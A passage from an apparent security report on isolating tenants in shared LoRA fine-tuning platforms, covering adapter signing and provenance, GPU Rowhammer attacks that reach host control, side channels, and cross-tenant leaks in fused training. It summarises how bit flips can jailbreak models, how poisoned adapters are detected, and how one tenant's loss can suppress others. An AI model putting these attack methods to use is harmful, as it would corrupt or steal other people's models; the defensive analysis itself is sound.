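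A shared serving engine makes this harder because it has to load adapters for many tenants. Giving it standing permission to read all of them would recreate the problem Unit 42 found. Instead, the control plane can issue a short-lived credential for a single adapter file each time the engine needs to load one. An attacker who took over the engine could still read the adapters already in its memory and any it loaded later, but could not copy the whole store.

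Encrypting each tenant's adapters with a separate key can make them harder to steal. In the ModeLeak test, permission to view the buckets was enough to copy the adapters. If the platform controls the use of each key separately, an attacker needs permission for both the file and the key. If the storage service instead decrypts files automatically for anyone allowed to read them, encryption adds no protection against a stolen token.

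Neither control would have stopped the Vertex AI swap. The attacker's bucket was open to every account, including any that Google might have created for that one customer, and the customer's encryption settings did not apply to its contents. Encryption could stop a swap if the loader itself decrypted every adapter with the tenant's key, using a method that also detects changes. A file encrypted with another key, or not encrypted at all, would then fail to load.

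### Write-once storage and ownership checks

Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten, whether by accident or by a neighbouring tenant with excessive permissions. It alone would not have helped in the Vertex AI case, because the attacker controlled the bucket and its settings. For stronger protection, the platform can also name each adapter by its digest. The serving engine then requests a specific digest and hashes the file it receives, so any substitute fails the check, wherever it came from.

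Adapters are small enough for a platform to keep every version. It still needs a way to delete old ones when a customer leaves or asks for deletion, so it should set a retention period.

Naming files by digest moves the risk to the record of which digest is the insurer's current model. Someone who can edit that record can send the insurer's requests to another valid adapter without changing any file. Only the control plane should be able to write to the record, and the platform should log every change. The record is much easier to guard and audit than the weights because it is far smaller.

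Ownership checks directly address the confused deputy problem. Google's first fix, on 31 March 2026, added a random string to the default bucket name to make it hard to guess. Its second, on 15 April, made the library verify that the bucket belonged to the customer's project, which protects the customer even if an attacker learns the name.

Both fixes are in software that customers run, so a customer with an old version of the library in a forgotten notebook doesn't benefit from them. The Hacker News advises checking every place where the library runs. A platform can avoid relying on customers to update by having the service agent also check who owns the bucket before it reads anything. Some customers will want to load models from a partner's bucket, so the platform would need to let them explicitly approve those exceptions.

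Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list a similar, earlier flaw in a different feature, Vertex AI Experiments. An outsider could also exploit that flaw by creating buckets with predictable names, and could then run code across tenants, steal models and poison them. Google had fixed it by version 1.133.0 of the affected software, but the upload function in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library still relied on a predictable name. Putting the ownership check in one routine that every feature must use would make such repeats less likely.

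### Signing adapters and checking them at load

A digest is useful only if the loader gets the expected value from a trustworthy source. The training program can sign the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature later. The signature can then be stored with the file, even in untrusted storage.

The current open standard for signing models is OMS, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signer hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. A signer can use company certificates, plain keys or Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates tied to an account's identity.

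Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others contributed to the standard, and NVIDIA is the clearest example of its regular use. The company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that automatically signed models under the uploader's identity. NGC and Kaggle distribute finished models, so a fine-tuning platform would have to build the same steps into its training jobs and serving engine.

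A loader that verifies adapter signatures has to check who signed the adapter as well as whether the signature is valid, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key. Using a single platform key for all tenants has a related weakness, because another tenant's adapter would also carry a valid signature. The signed information should therefore include the tenant and the model's name, and the loader should compare both with the request it is serving. The signed information should also include a version number, or an attacker could restore an old adapter that its tenant had withdrawn.

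Signing only the weights leaves other ways to change the model. An adapter's configuration file contains the constant that scales $BAx$ before the layer adds it to $Wx$. Setting that constant to zero would turn off the insurer's fine-tuning without changing any weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) exploits this kind of gap by altering prompt templates and accompanying files that the signature doesn't cover. That attack fails if the signature covers the whole bundle and the platform verifies the signature when it runs the model.

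The signed manifest should also identify the base model by its digest, because the same adapter produces different weights on a different base. The shared base also needs protection. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a backdoor written into base weights may have no separate component to remove, but that the weights can be compared directly with a trusted reference copy. If the publisher has signed the base model, the platform can make this comparison by checking the signature each time it loads the model.

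Converting a signed model creates a new file that the signature doesn't cover. Platforms often quantize models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly under their protocol. A dishonest converter could insert a backdoor and validly sign the result.

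This should be easier to fix inside a platform than on a public hub. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight quantized files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors, after supplying a compiler setting and some conversion details that the model descriptions omitted. A platform that runs its own converter can record those settings from the start, then repeat a sample of conversions on another machine and compare the digests.

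Checking weights at load takes time, though much less for adapters than for whole models. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took a CPU up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that slowest rate, a 35 MB adapter would take about a tenth of a second. Spoczynski and Melara estimate several minutes for a 100 GB model. The platform runs the longer check only when it loads a base model, which many tenants then share.

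A GPU can hash the weights much faster than a CPU. Gan and Ghodsi measured speed-ups of up to 269 times, although the range was only 1.1 to 30 times for SHA-256, which many CPUs accelerate in hardware. Their system hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory, which also removes the opportunity to tamper with a file between checking it and copying it to the GPU. The system is meant to catch tampering before this check. Detecting changes to weights already in use requires repeated checks.

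### Linking the adapter to its job and data

A signature on an adapter doesn't show how the adapter was made. CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, that a model has a certain digest, from a provenance claim, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs. A provenance record for the insurer's adapter would name the tenant and the job, list the job's settings, and give digests for the dataset, base model, training program and finished adapter. The platform signs the record, and the loader rejects any adapter without one.

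The dataset's digest matters most for isolation. Suppose another tenant's job could edit the insurer's training file, as Wiz's researchers could have done through the open file shares in SAP AI Core. The training program would train the adapter on the altered file and sign it correctly. The adapter would be contaminated but would still pass every check on it. If the insurer computes a digest of its dataset before uploading it, the training program can compare that digest with one computed from the data it reads, and stop before training begins if the two differ.

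Provenance records also help after an incident. If the provider learns that someone tampered with one version of its training program, it can list the adapters that version produced and retrain them. Without the records, it might have to treat every adapter on the platform as suspect.

Like a signature, the record is only as reliable as the software and people who create it. An attacker who controls the training program can make it sign a false account of what it did. The Kaggle prototype logs every signing event in Sigstore's transparency log, which makes secret signing easier to discover. A platform with confidential customers would probably want a private log, since a public one could reveal who is training models and when. OMS allows private Sigstore installations.

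Even an accurate record can't show that training was free of tampering. The insurer may have bought its examples from a supplier who planted a hidden behaviour in them. A correctly working platform would then train, sign and serve a backdoored adapter. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The backdoor would harm the insurer's customers, but it isn't weight contamination because no other tenant caused it.

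Inspecting the weights is a possible additional check, though the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRA weights as difficult to inspect directly for hidden backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of four kinds of attention matrix in an adapter's update and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. The classifier correctly separated clean from poisoned adapters in all their tests on three model families, without running the models.

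Those models had only two to three billion weights, and an attacker who knew which statistics the classifier used could try to train an adapter that looked normal on all of them. The method takes little enough compute to screen every adapter, but a platform shouldn't treat a pass as proof that an adapter is safe.

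## Dividing a GPU between tenants

A digest check at load confirms that the right weights have reached the GPU, but the insurer's adapter may then stay in GPU memory for days. Its safety there depends largely on how the platform divides the card. A tenant who can run code on the same card may be able to alter other tenants' weights or learn something about them, and running each tenant's job in a container or under gVisor does little to prevent either.

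### Five ways to share a card

With time-slicing, the GPU runs one tenant's program for a moment and then switches to another's. The switch doesn't empty the memory, so all the tenants' weights stay on the card together. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once on different parts of the chip. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of some NVIDIA server cards, divides the hardware into partitions, each with its own processing units and memory. A virtual GPU gives each virtual machine a share of the card that looks like a separate device. Passthrough, the method Kata Containers uses, gives one virtual machine the whole card.

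| Method | Memory | Caches | Faults and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | All tenants' data on the same chips, with page tables as the only barrier | One L2 cache for the whole card | One driver; a card reset stops everyone |
| MPS | As with time-slicing | One L2 cache, in use by several tenants at once | One driver; one tenant's fatal fault can stop the others |
| MIG | A reserved part for each tenant | A reserved part of L2, but some address-translation caches in common | Most faults stay in one partition; driver and firmware in common |
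| Virtual GPU | A fixed share for each virtual machine | One L2 cache, unless each share is a MIG partition | Separate guest drivers; host software and firmware in common |
| Passthrough | One tenant at a time, but possible leftovers from the last one | One tenant at a time | Firmware passes from tenant to tenant |

Red Hat, which sells software for running such clusters, considers passthrough the strongest of these and warns that time-slicing can't guarantee full isolation between processes. It recommends hardware partitions for serving models, but notes that MIG tenants still share a driver. SR-IOV, a standard that lets one device appear as several, separates the drivers more completely but adds overhead. AMD's Instinct cards support it.

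Tenants can have well-isolated clusters and still share a GPU with the weakest kind of isolation. NVIDIA's *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure* shows how to give three teams separate Kubernetes control planes, each with its own permissions and scheduler, while they all use fractions of one L40S card. Each team sees only its own workloads and can safely hold administrator rights. But this separation applies to the cluster's management interface, and the teams' data is still held in the same card's memory. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement for trusted internal teams and separate nodes for tenants who don't trust each other.

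### Why a sandbox does not protect GPU memory

A GPU has its own virtual memory. When a program running on it uses an address, the GPU looks up the matching physical location in a page table. The driver writes these tables and stores them in the GPU's memory, alongside the tenants' data. Each process has separate tables, so one process normally has no address for another's weights.

The sandboxes described earlier work on the CPU side. They filter system calls, restrict driver commands or put the driver in a guest kernel. Once a tenant's program is running on the GPU, it reads and writes GPU memory without making system calls, so these sandboxes can't check those accesses. The IOMMU can't either, because it governs only the GPU's access to host memory.

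The barrier between processes depends on page tables, which are stored in memory cells. If a tenant can change those cells without writing to them, the barrier fails even if the driver and the sandbox are working correctly.

### Flipping bits in a neighbour's weights

Rowhammer is an attack that can flip bits in another tenant's memory even though the attacker reads only its own. GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading any cell opens its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row thousands of times before the hardware next refreshes the neighbouring rows, a cell in one of them can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

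Memory makers have known about the problem for over a decade. Modern chips use a defence called target row refresh, which tracks rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many decoy rows to hide the ones used in the attack.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make a Rowhammer attack work on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. They attacked four of its memory banks and found eight bit flips. In tests on five image-recognition models, a single such flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

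One bit can do so much damage because the 16-bit format that the researchers attacked uses five of its bits to store an exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from zero to one multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. That value outweighs everything else the layer computes.

On a shared platform, the base model is a much larger target than any adapter, and a bit flip in its weights would affect every tenant. The signature check at load would miss the flip because it runs before the flip happens.

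*PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) jailbreaks language models with at most 25 targeted bit flips, so that they answer requests they were trained to refuse. This is more worrying than destroying a model, which is easy to notice. If a jailbroken model otherwise works normally, a tenant could serve it for a long time without realising that anything had changed.

GPUHammer worked only under four conditions. The attacker had to run its own program on the GPU, and its data had to share a memory bank with the victim's. This can happen when a cloud platform time-slices the GPU. The attacker also had to get the victim's data into one of the few places where a bit would flip, and error correction had to be off.

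### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

With only eight bit flips on a 48 GB card, an attacker has little choice about what to damage. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) made a single flip much more useful by aiming it at a page table. They arranged the card's memory so that one of the attacker's own page-table entries sat in a vulnerable spot. The flip changed the address in that entry so that it pointed to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program could then rewrite its own tables and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

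They used the same kind of card, again with error correction off. They tested six memory banks for 3.5 hours each and found 34 bit flips, nine of them in useful positions. Once a suitable flip was known, the attack took less than 20 seconds. It worked whether the victim's programs took turns with the attacker's or ran beside them under MPS.

Lin and colleagues first used this access for observation, copying model weights from a running language-model server. They also recovered secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Model weights are a much easier target because a serving engine keeps them there for days.

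They also tampered with cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does the matrix arithmetic for many AI programs. Changing one branch instruction among more than 5,000 reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as guessing randomly among 1,000 categories. The models ran at nearly the same speed as before.

Any customer would soon notice a model that was always wrong, although the researchers call this attack stealthy. Finding the cause would be harder. The weights were still correct, so this isn't strictly weight contamination, and hashing them again wouldn't detect the attack. Users normally can't inspect the library code in GPU memory either. The same write access would also let an attacker edit one tenant's adapter directly.

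The attack then spread from the GPU to the host. With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only a few areas of host memory, including buffers through which it sends messages to its driver. The driver did not check the lengths and positions in those messages, so Lin and colleagues were able to forge one that made it write outside its own buffer in the host kernel. From there they gained full administrator control. This flaw is separate from the memory flaw, and adding the missing checks would close this route to the host even on a card with vulnerable memory. The team confirmed the driver flaw across a range of driver versions and, using simulated bit flips, on two other GPU models.

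With GPU passthrough, the driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so the same forged message should compromise only the attacker's own guest kernel. The researchers tested only cards attached directly to the host.

Two other teams presented similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in the same conference session. Both also corrupt page tables to reach GPU and host memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that they reach the host only if the IOMMU is off, as it is by default in the BIOS. The *GeForge slides* show bit flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

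### What error-correcting memory prevents

All four attacks so far assumed that error-correcting memory, or ECC, was off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so the hardware can repair flipped bits. On these cards it takes 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, and slows programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud services that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

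NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* argues that this was good advice against the attacks known at the time. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made it less reassuring by finding a way to open the important rows much more often than the decoys. In the paper's comparison of all five attacks, this increased the number of bit flips on the same model of card with ECC off.

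| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image models |
| GeForge | 18 | Access to GPU memory, and to the host if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Access to GPU memory, and control of the host even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to GPU memory, and to the host if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host even with ECC on |

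ECC on these cards appears to protect each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. It can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip elsewhere. The hardware then "corrects" a fourth bit, reports success and passes on the wrong data. Triple flips are rare when an attack produces a few dozen flips per gigabyte, but become realistic at a hundred thousand per gigabyte.

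Lin and colleagues attacked four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on. They caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one silent triple bit flip. They used the triple flip to gain control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They could also use some of the detected errors, because the card kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, but this required the IOMMU to be off. In both cases the attacker was the only tenant on the card. The team tested ECC only on this card. Its other cards were rented from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

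ECC is still worth enabling despite its overhead. GPUThor needed about a minute to find a useful flip on the A6000 and complete the attack with ECC off, but the search alone took about four days with ECC on. The weak spots differ from card to card, so an attacker has to search the same physical card that it will later share with the victim. A platform can make this harder by limiting how long a tenant can use one card and assigning cards unpredictably.

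An attacker may only want to crash the card. On the A6000, each unrepairable error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The team could cause about one such error an hour, which it estimates would make a machine unavailable for 5.5 hours a day. NVIDIA's A100 and later server cards can limit the error to the program that triggered it, but this doesn't help against silent triple bit flips.

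Operators can look for an attack by monitoring the counter of errors that ECC has corrected. But any ordinary user on the card can read the same counter, and the researchers used it to tell when they had caused a bit flip. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so operators should raise an alarm at the first sharp increase.

### Cards without a demonstrated attack

The most powerful AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use stacked memory called HBM instead of GDDR6. Nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU with HBM when GPUBreach was written. The later GPUThor study found no bit flips on the HBM cards it tested, or on its GDDR6X cards and newer-generation cards with GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that the spring 2026 attacks worked on most of 25 GDDR6 cards but on none with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

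This is good news for platforms that train large models, because they mostly use HBM. But a card's memory isn't proven safe because an attack failed to flip bits on it. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM2 cells flipped after about 20,000 openings of a neighbouring row, while GPUThor's GDDR6 cards needed between 12,300 and 15,800. HBM cells therefore seem somewhat harder to flip, but not immune. The built-in defences may account for much of the difference in attack results, and those defences also held on GDDR6 until someone found a way around them.

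NVIDIA said in a 2025 security notice that Rowhammer might affect cards from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, which are common in data centres. Many of these cards have a further layer of error correction inside the memory chips. It turns on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Researchers have already defeated this kind of error correction in ordinary computer memory.

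GPUBreach leaves out MIG because it is mainly a feature of HBM cards, and lists the attack's effect under MIG as unknown. The attack relies on a memory feature that lets the CPU and GPU share addresses, which is also available under MIG. If someone finds a way to flip bits in HBM, platforms shouldn't assume that a MIG partition will contain the damage. This feature is off when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, so GPUBreach doesn't work there. However, a simpler attack that flips bits directly in a neighbour's weights, as GPUHammer did, doesn't need the feature.

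All five attacks also require the attacker to run its own program on the GPU. A customer of a fine-tuning API who can only upload examples would first have to take over the provider's training program.

### Leftover data and side channels

A tenant can sometimes observe a neighbour without flipping any bits, most simply by reading what the last program left in memory. In 2014, researchers recovered images of web pages from GPU memory. Ten years later Sorensen and Khlaaf, in *LeftoverLocals*, reconstructed a language model's responses from local memory, a small, fast working area on the GPU. One tenant's program could read another's data because nothing cleared local memory before the program started. They found the flaw on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but not on NVIDIA's.

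Clearing memory keeps the next tenant from reading leftover data, but it is not enough to protect tenants who share a card at the same time through time-slicing or MPS. In the encryption-key attack, NVIDIA's software cleared the memory after use, but the attacker read the keys before then. The newly zeroed areas even helped the attacker work out where the victim had stored the keys.

A tenant can also learn about its neighbour by timing memory reads. If two tenants share the GPU's L2 cache, one can fill the cache with its own data, wait, and then measure how long it takes to read that data again. Slow reads mean that the other tenant's work has pushed some of it out. By repeating this, an attacker can learn the pattern of its neighbour's memory use, which depends on the size and structure of the neighbour's model. An attacker may not need a timer. The GPUBreach attacker learned when its victim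 was storing data by repeatedly checking how much GPU memory was free, which any program is allowed to do.

Lin and colleagues list several attacks of this type. *Leaky DNN* (2020) used the switches between programs on a time-sliced GPU to learn about a neural network, and *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) obtained similar information across several connected GPUs. A 2025 attack, *Not So Refreshing*, exploited a Rowhammer defence to leak information. Dedicated attackers can probably learn what kind of model another tenant is running and when it is busy. Copying the hundreds of thousands of weights or more in a private adapter this way would be much harder, and none of these papers demonstrates it.

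MIG gives each tenant its own part of the L2 cache, which should block the simplest version of the cache attack. But *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang et al., 2023) showed that partitions still affected each other through the caches that store recent address translations, and used this to build a covert channel between two partitions. A covert channel needs a cooperating sender, so it matters most if a tenant runs code it doesn't fully trust. An attacker could also try to use the shared caches to spy on an unsuspecting neighbour, but the signal would be weaker.

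### Links between cards, and monitoring data

Giving each tenant a whole card removes most of these channels, but servers often connect their GPUs with fast links such as NVLink. Red Hat warns that, by default, the cards on such a link may be able to exchange data freely. Passing a card through to a virtual machine controls which host memory the card can reach, but doesn't by itself separate it from other cards on the link. *NVBleed* (2025) used these links as a side channel between NVIDIA GPUs.

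The operator therefore has to divide the links into groups that match the tenants, and the scheduler has to know about those groups. Suppose GPUs 0 to 3 form one group and GPUs 4 to 7 another. A scheduler that knows only how many GPUs are free might give one tenant GPUs 0 to 2 and another GPUs 3 to 6. The second tenant's job would run slowly because its GPUs are in different groups, and the two tenants would share a link. This can't happen within a Kata machine, because NVIDIA requires all of the machine's passed-through GPUs to go to one virtual machine.

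Monitoring can reveal tenants' activity even if their hardware is fully separate. Platforms commonly run NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's memory use, power draw, error counts and unique ID. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that in spring 2026 the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing this data to the internet without a password, covering over 12,000 GPUs.

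Anyone watching the insurer's GPU through such a page could see when the insurer trained a model, for how long and roughly how much memory it used. The unique ID would also help a Rowhammer attacker recognise a card they had already searched. About a quarter of the servers also had a flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring service and possibly slow the tenants' jobs. NVIDIA fixed this flaw in version 4.8.2. Even if a shared platform takes the exporter off the public internet, a tenant's job may still be able to reach it from inside, as Wiz's researchers reached SAP's internal services. Each tenant should therefore see figures only for its own cards.

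### When to share, partition or dedicate

The right way to divide a GPU depends first on whether tenants can run their own code on it, and then on whether they trust each other. The type of memory matters mainly when tenants don't trust each other.

| Who runs code on the GPU | GDDR6 card | HBM card |
|---|---|---|
| Only the provider | Share, with ECC on | Share, with ECC on |
| Teams that trust each other | Time-slicing or MPS, with ECC on | Time-slicing or MPS; MIG if teams need guaranteed capacity |
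| Tenants who don't trust each other | A whole card each, through passthrough, with ECC and the IOMMU on | MIG for less sensitive work; otherwise a whole card each |

If only the provider runs code on the GPU, sharing it adds little risk unless someone takes over the provider's program. The greater danger is that this program will mix up tenants' weights, and dividing the GPU differently won't prevent that.

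The rule for GDDR6 is strict because attacks on it went from eight bit flips on one card to control of the host with ECC on in about a year. A platform that can't afford a whole card for each untrusted tenant should move those tenants to MIG partitions on HBM cards, or stop accepting their code and offer a fine-tuning API instead. MIG is a reasonable compromise because nobody has shown one tenant altering another's weights across partitions, but platforms shouldn't use it for adapters whose theft would seriously harm their owners.

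Operators should check these settings on every machine, because the defaults are often wrong. After GPUThor, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, advised its members to confirm that ECC is on and that the IOMMU is enforcing its limits. It warned that updating the driver doesn't fully solve the problem, and told members to start with shared GDDR6 systems whose users can run any code.

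Whenever a card or partition passes to a new tenant, the platform should clear its memory, including the fast on-chip memory, and reset it if possible. The platform should also check the card's memory error log. Each memory bank on the A6000 has eight spare rows to replace faulty ones, and Lin and colleagues used up all eight in one bank within 18 hours. Later errors in that bank persisted through resets and reboots. The platform should return a card in that state to the manufacturer instead of assigning it to another tenant.

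## Training several tenants' adapters on one base model

A fine-tuning provider may train dozens of customers' adapters at once in one program, on a single copy of the base model. This is called fused fine-tuning. The insurer's adapter then shares a process with other customers' adapters, possibly including a competitor's, and only the program's arithmetic and bookkeeping keep them separate.

### How MuxTune trains several adapters together

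Xue and colleagues presented one such system, MuxTune, at the NSDI systems conference in May 2026. When a job arrives for a base model already in memory, the scheduler can send the job to the running program, which attaches a new adapter without reloading the model. The base model stays frozen, and each job keeps its own adapter.

The program can then share the base by interleaving the jobs, running one tenant's examples through the model and then another's, or by batching them. Suppose the insurer contributes eight letters to a batch and a retailer four product reviews, each 64 tokens long. The program stacks them into 768 rows, one per token, and each base layer multiplies all 768 by its weights in one operation. The program sends the first 512 rows to the insurer's adapter and the other 256 to the retailer's, then adds each adapter's output to the matching rows.

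Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each trainable weight should change. MuxTune computes a separate loss (a measure of error) for each tenant, but again does the base model's part of the work for all rows together. It combines both kinds of sharing by batching small jobs into groups that take turns.

*MARLaaS* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and then learns from their scores. It batches several adapters during generation, which takes most of the time, and interleaves the phases of different tasks.

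### What the sharing saves

Providers train several tenants' adapters on one base model to reduce costs. *LobRA* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another system for joint training, is motivated by the provider's need to process fine-tuning requests more cheaply. Xue and colleagues report up to 2.33 times the throughput and 5.29 times less memory.

Both figures compare MuxTune with software that gives every job its own copy of the base model. Against a system that already shares the base, the gains were 1.64 times in the same throughput test and 1.46 times in memory. The 5.29-times memory saving is for 32 jobs, but the separate copies ran out of memory after 15, so the figure assumes a machine without that limit. The paper also gives a throughput gain of 5.29 times over NVIDIA's NeMo framework on H100 GPUs, which is inconsistent with its headline maximum of 2.33, so the smaller number is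 the safer guide.

Most of the memory saving comes from holding one copy of the base model, which doesn't require mixing tenants in a batch. Mixing mainly helps small jobs that would otherwise leave the GPU partly idle. When Xue and colleagues switched off the step that fuses jobs into batches, throughput fell by 36.1% with light workloads but only 6.25% with heavy ones. A platform with large jobs could therefore train its tenants in turn and lose little throughput.

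### The condition for keeping adapters separate

Let $x_n$ be the input to a layer for row $n$, and let $t(n)$ be the tenant who owns that row. Leaving out LoRA's constant scaling factor, the layer computes

$$y_n = W x_n + B_{t(n)} A_{t(n)} x_n$$

Let $L$ be the sum of all the tenants' losses, and let $g_n$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $y_n$, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that row's output. The gradients for one tenant's adapter are then

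$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_t} = \sum_{n:\,t(n)=t} g_n (A_t x_n)^\top \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_t} = \sum_{n:\,t(n)=t} B_t^\top g_n x_n^\top$$

Both sums run only over tenant $t$'s own rows, because $A_t$ and $B_t$ don't appear in anyone else's output.

Isolation also requires that neither $x_n$ nor $g_n$ carry another tenant's data. In the first layer, $x_n$ comes from the tenant's own text. In later layers, it comes from the layer below, where the same formula applies. Attention combines rows, but only rows from the same sequence, which belongs to one tenant. In the backward pass, each row passes down the gradient $W^\top g_n + A_t^\top B_t^\top g_n$, which also contains no other tenant's data.

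So if $W$ never changes, every row reaches the right adapter, and the optimiser updates each adapter only from its own gradients, then one tenant's data cannot affect another tenant's weights over any number of training steps.

The one quantity that would mix tenants is the gradient for the base itself:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{n} g_n x_n^\top$$

This sum covers every row in the batch. Freezing $W$ prevents the program from applying the sum to it, so freezing isolates tenants as well as saving memory. Some other fine-tuning methods need more care, such as Diff Pruning, which MuxTune also supports. Diff Pruning selects a subset of the model's own weights to change, so on a shared base the program has to store each tenant's changes as a separate difference.

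The result is exact in theory, but a GPU only approximates it because it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The last digits of the insurer's weights can therefore depend on how many other tenants share the batch. Xue and colleagues cite a mean-square deviation of 0.07 as evidence that fused training converges consistently. This is reassuring about the adapters' quality, but it is weak evidence of isolation because a deviation of that kind could mask a small leak.

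### Errors that would open a path

Each part of the condition can fail. The failures below are design errors to test for, inferred from the mathematics and from how training software commonly works rather than from documented incidents.

Developers might leave part of the base trainable, such as a bias or a normalisation weight that they forgot to freeze. Every tenant's data would then change a weight that all the tenants use. AdamW, a common optimiser, also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, even if the weight's gradient is always zero. If someone registers such a base weight with it by mistake, the weight would lose about 1% of its value over 10,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01.

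Rows can also reach the wrong adapter. If the program counts one row too many for the insurer, the first token of the retailer's first review passes through the insurer's adapter and contributes to its gradients. If the program swaps two adapter numbers, each tenant receives an adapter trained on the other's data. This contaminates both adapters and may also let each tenant observe the other's data, since a model can sometimes reproduce its training text. If the retailer's job ends and the insurer takes over its memory slot, a delayed retry from the retailer's job that still uses the old slot number could update the insurer's adapter.

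Training programs often pack several short sequences into a long one to avoid wasting computation on padding. They use an attention mask to stop tokens in one sequence from attending to tokens in another. If the retailer's text comes before the insurer's and the mask is wrong, the insurer's tokens attend to the retailer's, which changes the insurer's gradients. In the backward pass, gradients from the insurer's loss also flow through the retailer's tokens into the retailer's adapter. MuxTune avoids this by packing only sequences from the same job.

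Tenants can also affect each other in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert accepts. If the limit applies to the whole batch, one tenant's tokens can fill it and change how the model processes another's, even though every row reaches the right adapter.

An optimiser that treats all the adapters as one model can make unwanted updates even when the gradients are correct. Adam, which AdamW builds on, keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight. If the retailer's request triggers a step for every adapter, that average may change the insurer's adapter too, even though the insurer had no examples in the batch.

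### How one tenant's gradients can shrink another's

Gradient clipping is one normal training technique that becomes a fault when tenants share it. Training programs often scale down the whole gradient when its overall size, or norm, exceeds a limit, so that one unusual batch can't change the weights too much.

Suppose the insurer's gradient has norm 1, the retailer's has norm 100, and the limit is 1. If the program clips them together, the combined norm is

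$$\sqrt{1^2 + 100^2} \approx 100.005$$

The program divides both gradients by 100.005. The retailer's then has a norm of almost exactly 1, but the insurer's falls to about 0.01, although it was already within the limit. If the program clips each tenant's gradient separately, it scales the retailer's down to a norm of 1 and leaves the insurer's unchanged.

Adam partly offsets this because it divides the running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient is 100 times smaller, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the update stays nearly the same. A retailer with consistently large gradients might therefore do the insurer little harm.

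The protection fails when the factor changes. Suppose the retailer's job ends after a long run, and the insurer's clipped gradients jump from 0.01 back to 1. Adam's average of squared gradients adjusts much more slowly than its average of gradients, so the insurer's updates would be too large for a while. With Adam's usual settings and an otherwise constant gradient, the next update would be about 3.3 times the normal size, and the updates would peak at about 6.6 times normal a dozen steps later. Plain gradient descent doesn't offset the factor, so the insurer's adapter would learn 100 times more slowly while the retailer's job ran.

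This counts as contamination because the retailer's activity changes the insurer's weights, even though none of the retailer's text reaches the insurer's adapter. An attacker could also cause it deliberately. Thinking Machines says that Tinker customers supply their own loss function. On a service that allowed this and clipped all tenants' gradients together, a customer could multiply its loss by 100 and suppress everyone else's training.

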